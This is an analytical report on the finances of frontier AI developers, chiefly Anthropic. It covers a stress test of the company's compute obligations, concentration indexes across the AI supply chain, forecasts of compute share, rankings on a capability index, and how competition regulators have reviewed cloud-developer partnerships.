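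Most customers have so far chosen to stay and spend more. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the past year, and about 250 of them over $10 million. These figures are good evidence that customers find Claude useful, but weak evidence that they are tied to it, because a company that can multiply its use without signing a new contract can usually cut it just as easily.

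A customer can switch models far more easily than a developer can switch chips. A software company can often direct its requests to a different model within days, although it then has to retest its product and may have to rewrite instructions it had tuned for Claude. Switching is harder for a company that has built Claude into many internal tools.

Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch. Kahn reports that the company offers large customers lower prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Customers who accept give up some freedom for a better price, as Anthropic did with its cloud suppliers. If many accept, the $10.8 billion should rise faster than revenue.

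Anthropic accepts the mismatch because it has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. According to EconoTimes, Amodei warned that ordering too little sends customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave the company unable to pay. A developer whose customers can leave easily has a stronger reason to order early, because it will lose them if it runs short of capacity.

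### A stress test of Anthropic's commitments

The test below covers the twelve months from October 2026, when $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations comes due. It compares three revenue totals for that year: 20% below the third-quarter rate of $68 billion, equal to it, and 50% above it.

The cash balances below also depend on Anthropic's non-compute spending and its starting cash. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion. Subtracting $9.8 billion of compute and the $2.0 billion non-cash donation charge leaves $5.7 billion, or about $23 billion a year, for staff and everything else. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Parekh. The listing and private placement added about $118 billion before fees, for a total of roughly $249 billion. Tully puts the June figure at $122 billion, which would lower every cash balance below by about $10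 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Revenue falls by a fifth | Revenue is flat | Revenue grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 54.4 | 68.0 | 102.0 |
| Obligations due | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Other costs | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −39.3 | −25.7 | +8.3 |
| Cash left in September 2027 | 210 | 223 | 257 |
| Cash left at the end of 2030, if revenue stays at that level | None after about March 2030 | None after about November 2030 | 133 |

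The first year is not dangerous for Anthropic, which could pay $94 billion of obligations and other costs with no revenue and still have over $150 billion. To break even, it needs revenue about 38% above the third-quarter rate, which would take growth of roughly 13% a quarter. Even after slowing, its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter.

The last row is more worrying. After September 2027, the obligations average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If revenue stopped growing now, Anthropic would take about four years to use up the proceeds of the largest stock market listing on record. If revenue fell by a fifth and stayed there, the money would run out around eight months earlier. Neither case is likely, given how quickly the company's sales have grown, but $68 billion of annual revenue is too little for the contracts it has signed.

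The test favors Anthropic in some respects. It leaves out tax, new contracts and any premium for short-term capacity. The $70.7 billion also seems to include SpaceX's charges only up to the earliest exit dates. Cape Fear Advisors puts other commitments for the same year at about $50 billion, and the remaining $20 billion or so is roughly what SpaceX could charge by the end of May. Keeping all of SpaceX's capacity through September would add perhaps $15 billion, raising the flat case's shortfall to about $41 billion.

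It is too harsh in other respects. The fees Anthropic pays resellers would fall with sales, and some of the $209.5 billion of conditional commitments after September 2027 may never come due. Anthropic could also sell more shares or borrow, though investors would want much better terms from a company whose revenue had stalled. It could sublet spare capacity if its contracts allow, but its competitors would probably have spare capacity too.

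### Whether several contracts reduce dependence

The main evidence against lock-in is that both developers now buy from several clouds and use several kinds of chip. OpenAI is adding Amazon's Trainium and AMD's chips to the Nvidia chips it already uses. It has also designed its own chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom, which plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of the chips in its 2027 financial year, according to 鲍 and 张. OpenAI has already benefited from having a choice of suppliers, since AMD promised it almost free shares to win its orders.

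Contracts with several suppliers protect a developer well against trouble at one of them, but not against a fall in demand. If Alder buys $250 million of computing a year from each of four clouds and one fails, it loses a quarter of its computing, rather than all of it as it would with a single $1 billion contract. But if Alder's customers need 40% less, it still owes $1 billion either way. The four contracts may even leave it less room to adjust, because it has to meet four separate minimums before it can move any work to the cheapest supplier.

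Anthropic can't move much money between Google, Amazon and Microsoft unless its total spending grows, though it can choose which chip runs a particular job. Its minimum spending commitments to the three companies, spread evenly over the contracts' terms, average about $34 billion a year, or 87% of the rate at which it was spending on all compute in the third quarter.

A long list of suppliers can also obscure their dependence on the same technology. Anthropic's contract with Google's cloud and its equipment leases through Broadcom are both mainly for TPUs, so a serious problem with TPU production would affect both suppliers. Parekh puts the leases at about $161 billion, and Forlini puts them at $125.2 billion before interest. Together, the contract and leases account for 27% to 31% of the $900.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors counts Google's shareholding and its cloud contract as two of the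 eighteen ties between Anthropic and its partners, so they involve fewer than eighteen companies.

Companies have also renegotiated their contracts, which suggests that the terms are less rigid than they look, but in most of these cases the developer made a larger commitment in return. OpenAI won more freedom from Microsoft in three rounds of talks, but took on new Azure commitments in the first two. Anthropic got more capacity from SpaceX by accepting a longer period without an exit.

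All of those talks took place while demand was growing. No supplier is publicly known to have waived a large minimum payment because a frontier developer needed less than it had contracted for. Oracle or Nscale might well accept lower payments from its largest customer to avoid losing it. Google and Amazon would risk less by being stricter with Anthropic, although their stakes in the company give them a reason not to be.

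## How to judge whether capabilities are becoming concentrated

Developers and suppliers can depend heavily on each other without the strongest AI being concentrated in a few companies. Money, compute, model capability, and sales can each become concentrated, and each helps produce the next but doesn't guarantee it. Google owned more AI chips than anyone else and still fell behind on capability in the summer of 2026. SpaceX had spare chips and rented them to rivals. Moonshot, a Chinese developer with far less compute, had the third-best model on a leading index that July.

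Funding is now concentrated in two specialist companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, where it was once concentrated in one. Each has raised roughly $200 billion since late 2024, while the smaller developers have each raised a few billion dollars at most.

### Measuring concentration with one number

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, has 40% of a market, its rival Cedar has 30%, and two smaller companies have 20% and 10%. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 3.3, so this market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equally sized companies. If Cedar bought the smallest company, the index would rise to 3,600.

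American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of the AI supply chain:

| Stage | Index | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | About 1,150 | 19% |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 63% for the top three |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | About 57% |
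| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | 8,100 | 90% (TSMC) |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | About 10,000 | 100% (ASML) |

On these figures, the models are the least concentrated stage. But OpenRouter passes requests to whichever model a customer picks, so its users switch easily, and its data excludes customers who buy directly from a developer. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity, but they surely earn a much smaller share of the industry's revenue.

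Sales are probably more concentrated than use. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's would be roughly $14 billion if it counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Those two companies' sales alone would put the index above 1,800 unless all other developers together sold more than about $21 billion of AI services in the quarter. Google and Meta don't publish the figures needed to check this.

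The index also depends on whether partners are counted as one company. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives shares of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023: 39% for OpenAI, 30% for Microsoft and 7% for Google. Counted separately, the three contribute 2,470 to the index. Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one company raises the contribution to 4,810. The appropriate figure lies between these, because the partners also competed for customers.

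### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, with about three-quarters of Google's share in its own TPUs. If the other four companies split the remaining 46% equally, the five would score about 1,150 on the index, and they would score higher if the split were uneven.

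Akimitsu's estimate that one firm supplies 86% of AI chips probably covers only chips sold on the open market, because Google's TPUs alone provide nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute.

Chip ownership doesn't reliably show who can train frontier models, because Google and Meta share their chips among many uses, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

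| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceX's AI business | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The index for these five developers is about 2,220. Five equal developers would score 2,000, so none was far ahead of the rest, and Google may even have had more compute than OpenAI. The order also depends on whose compute is counted when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts on this, which can change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%.

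All five together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. Since OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, the five used between 35% and 53%. That broadly fits the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, published in May 2026. The rest of the world's AI compute runs recommendation systems, advertising, smaller companies' models and much else.

### The forecast that two companies will hold most of it

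Dylan Patel, who founded the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. In Dwarkesh's podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he argued that the two companies earn more from each chip than anyone else, so they can outbid other buyers for new ones.

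The table follows Patel's figures, starting from about 4 gigawatts for the two companies at the beginning of 2026. It uses the middle of each range.

| Year | World adds | OpenAI and Anthropic take | They hold at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | About 30% | 13 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 40–50% | 35 GW |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 70–80% | 88 GW |

The world would have a little over 200 gigawatts by then, so the two companies' 88 gigawatts would be only about 44% of the total. Their forecast share is more than half because newer chips do more computation per watt. Patel puts the improvement at three to five times. If every watt added from 2026 onwards counts as four older ones, the two companies end up with 52%.

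So the forecast depends almost entirely on 2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic took half of that year's new compute instead of three-quarters, they would not have taken more than half of what the world added in any year, so better chips couldn't lift them above half of the total.

Patel says the two companies might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt a year to take three-quarters, compared with the $10 million to $15 million that compute costs now. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it could afford such prices only if its revenue per chip kept rising. Patel also cites regulation and decisions to hold back the best models as obstacles, and doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell so much of their capacity.

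Epoch AI identified another limit in May. Developers have grown faster than the world's supply of compute by taking a larger share of it, but once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as factories make chips.

Even if the forecast comes true, "control" will mean something weaker than ownership, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute.

### How far ahead the leading models are

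Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. It sometimes revises the tests, so scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, but the gaps between models' scores on any one date are informative.

| Date in 2026 | Developers near the top |
|---|---|
| January | OpenAI 50, Anthropic 49, Google 48 |
| Early June | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached 51 |
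| 17 July | Anthropic 60, OpenAI 59, Moonshot 57, SpaceX 54, Zhipu 51, Meta 51 |
| 27 October | Anthropic 58, OpenAI 57, Google 50, Moonshot 46 |
| 28 October | Google takes first place with 60 |

The January scores come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, and the June and July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index with its 27 October scores. By mid-November OpenAI's model ranked second, and Willison reproduced a slide that shows a score of 61 for Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon.

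The number of developers close together at the top therefore rose from two to six in the five months to July, then fell to three by late 2026. A trend projected from the first two counts would have wrongly predicted a further rise.

Developers' rankings can change quickly, as Google's did. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier developer and had no chance of regaining the lead. A few weeks later, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's flagship model was still missing and that Meta had overtaken Google. Google was back in the top three by the end of September and in first place four weeks later. SemiAnalysis' failed prediction is a reason for caution about the 2028 forecast, which comes from the firm's founder. Google's recovery suggests that a company with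 enough chips and money can come back from a bad year, which a small developer might not survive.

Open-weight models trailed the leading models by about four months in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the figure is also a reasonable estimate of how far China trailed.

The gap looked larger by autumn. When Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Some of the increase may come from the tests rather than the models, because 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. If trailing developers had been tuning their models to public tests, the earlier 3-point gap understated how far behind they were.

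A lag of months is still surprisingly small given the difference in compute. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, and expects Anthropic to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, or 25 to 50 times as much. One reason for the small lag is that final training runs use only a small share of a leading developer's compute. Patel says the main training of Anthropic's Mythos model used under 200 megawatts for about two months.

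Concentration looks much higher by country than by developer. Akimitsu applied the index to the number of frontier models each developer produced in 2025 and got about 490, which is very low. Grouping the same kind of count by country gives about 5,500 for the first part of 2026, because nearly all the models came from the United States and China.

### The argument from scale

Korinek and Vipra give the best-known economic case for expecting concentration. Training is a fixed cost, so a developer with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. One model also serves many industries. Spending on compute for frontier training has roughly tripled every year, and as the cost of staying at the frontier rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers.

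Suppose customers pay AI developers enough to leave $12 billion a year after the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $2 billion a year. The market can then support six developers. If the frontier cost triples to $6 billion while the $12 billion doubles, the market can support four, but if both triple, it can still support six.

How many developers the market can support therefore depends on whether sales or costs grow faster, and Korinek and Vipra say this is unclear. Sales kept up in the year to the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute costs. But the company's growth has since slowed, and the market will support fewer developers if costs keep rising and sales don't.

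Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. In 2024 xAI reached third place on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Entry has since become far more expensive, and xAI became part of SpaceX even after raising $42 billion.

#### Cheaper imitation

A follower can spend much less than a leader because it knows which methods worked. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models.

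DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, published in December 2024, puts the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra a year earlier. Both figures leave out earlier experiments, so they are reasonably comparable, but they understate the cost of becoming a frontier developer. If final runs made up a tenth of DeepSeek's research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole programme would have cost closer to $56 million, excluding salaries.

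Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reportedly cost $4.6 million to train, though CNBC, quoted in Willison (2025), said it couldn't verify that figure. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be tiny compared with what OpenAI and Anthropic spend.

Prices have also fallen quickly. In April 2026, three Chinese open-weight models performed comparably to the leading closed models for between one-sixth and half the price, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In July, OpenAI released a model that scored one point below Anthropic's best on the index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's. A company that needs only what the best models could do a few months ago can choose among many sellers.

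Cheap imitation limits what leaders can charge for older models, but imitators remain behind because they copy what someone else has already paid to discover. If the newest capability is also the most valuable, for business or military power, a few months' lead may be worth a great deal.

#### Whether the leaders pull away

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with internet platforms, where fierce competition often left only one or two companies. But they note that ChatGPT users gain little from other people using it, whereas a social network improves as more people join. Data from users helps somewhat, and habit keeps some customers from switching, but these forces are weaker than the ones that made platforms dominant.

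They consider one force specific to AI, a feedback loop in research. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, as Anthropic already does with the code Claude writes. A small lead grows into a large one if each improvement speeds up the next by enough, but it stays small if further progress gets harder just as quickly.

Public indexes are a weak test of whether capabilities are becoming concentrated, because they cover only released models. Patel said in August that the best model in existence had finished training in February. If a developer's internal models are six months ahead of its products, and open-weight models are four months behind those products, the developer leads open-weight models by ten months. Developers that are behind also can't distil an unreleased model, because they can't use it.

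Patel argues, though, that when a developer holds models back, its revenue per chip stalls while rivals catch up with the models it has on sale, leaving less money for compute. A leader could therefore pull ahead in capability while losing ground in sales. The lag in months is the figure to follow. If it exceeds four months on private tests for several releases in a row, the loop is probably at work. October's wider gap is an early hint, but it comes from a single measurement.

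### What competition authorities found and did

The FTC's January 2025 staff report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's cloud partnerships identified three risks. A cloud company's deal with one developer could leave other developers short of computing capacity and engineers. Contracts and technical ties could make changing partners expensive for the developer. The cloud company could also learn sensitive technical and business information that its rivals don't have.

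The staff didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. The partnerships they described date from before nearly all of today's large compute commitments, so the risk from switching costs has probably grown since. The risk that a partner would deny compute to other developers looks smaller, now that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all supply both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined five deals under its merger rules and didn't block any of them.

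| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024, outside the rules | The stake was too small to give Microsoft influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024, cleared | A merger in effect, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, outside the rules | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, outside the rules | Google had no material influence over Anthropic |
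| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, outside the rules | Microsoft had influence but not control |

In its Inflection decision, the CMA looked beyond share ownership. Microsoft had hired the start-up's co-founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence. The CMA treated this as a merger because Microsoft had taken over the working parts of the business.

Shareholdings mostly fell outside merger rules because those rules generally apply when one company gains a new degree of power over another. In Britain the lowest degree is "material influence" over a company's policy, and the next is control in practice. The CMA found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, long before the inquiry began. The partnership would have come within the rules only if Microsoft had later gained control, and the CMA concluded that it hadn't. The CMA added that this wasn't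 a finding that the partnership was harmless.

The European Union's merger rules set a higher bar, requiring lasting control. In June 2024, the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said Microsoft did not have such control over OpenAI.

American law is broader as written, since it can forbid buying even part of a company if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. But companies generally don't have to notify the authorities before buying non-voting shares, the kind Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. An authority that objects has to identify the harm on its own and prove it in court.

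The US Justice Department came closest to forcing a sale. After winning its case over Google's search monopoly, it asked the court in November 2024 to make Google give up its stakes in AI companies. It dropped the request in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of new investments instead. Google later bought about $10 billion more of Anthropic's shares at the November 2026 listing.

Merger rules also don't cover much of what gives a cloud company power over a developer. A ten-year minimum purchase commitment can tie Anthropic to Amazon more closely than voting rights would, but signing one doesn't normally count as a merger. Authorities have therefore turned to rules on how large companies behave, which don't depend on a change of control. In July 2025 a CMA panel recommended considering such rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, and the decision on whether to open investigations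 was left until early 2026. The European Commission opened inquiries into the same two businesses in November 2025 and aimed to finish in about a year.

The antitrust suit that AI subscribers filed in September 2026 doesn't challenge the cloud companies' shareholdings.

None of these measures reaches the most concentrated parts of the supply chain. TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands, and Akimitsu argues that governments can influence such bottlenecks only through export controls and by paying for factories at home. A failure at either company would hold back every frontier developer. In a shortage, the developers with the most money and the earliest orders would get most of the available chips.
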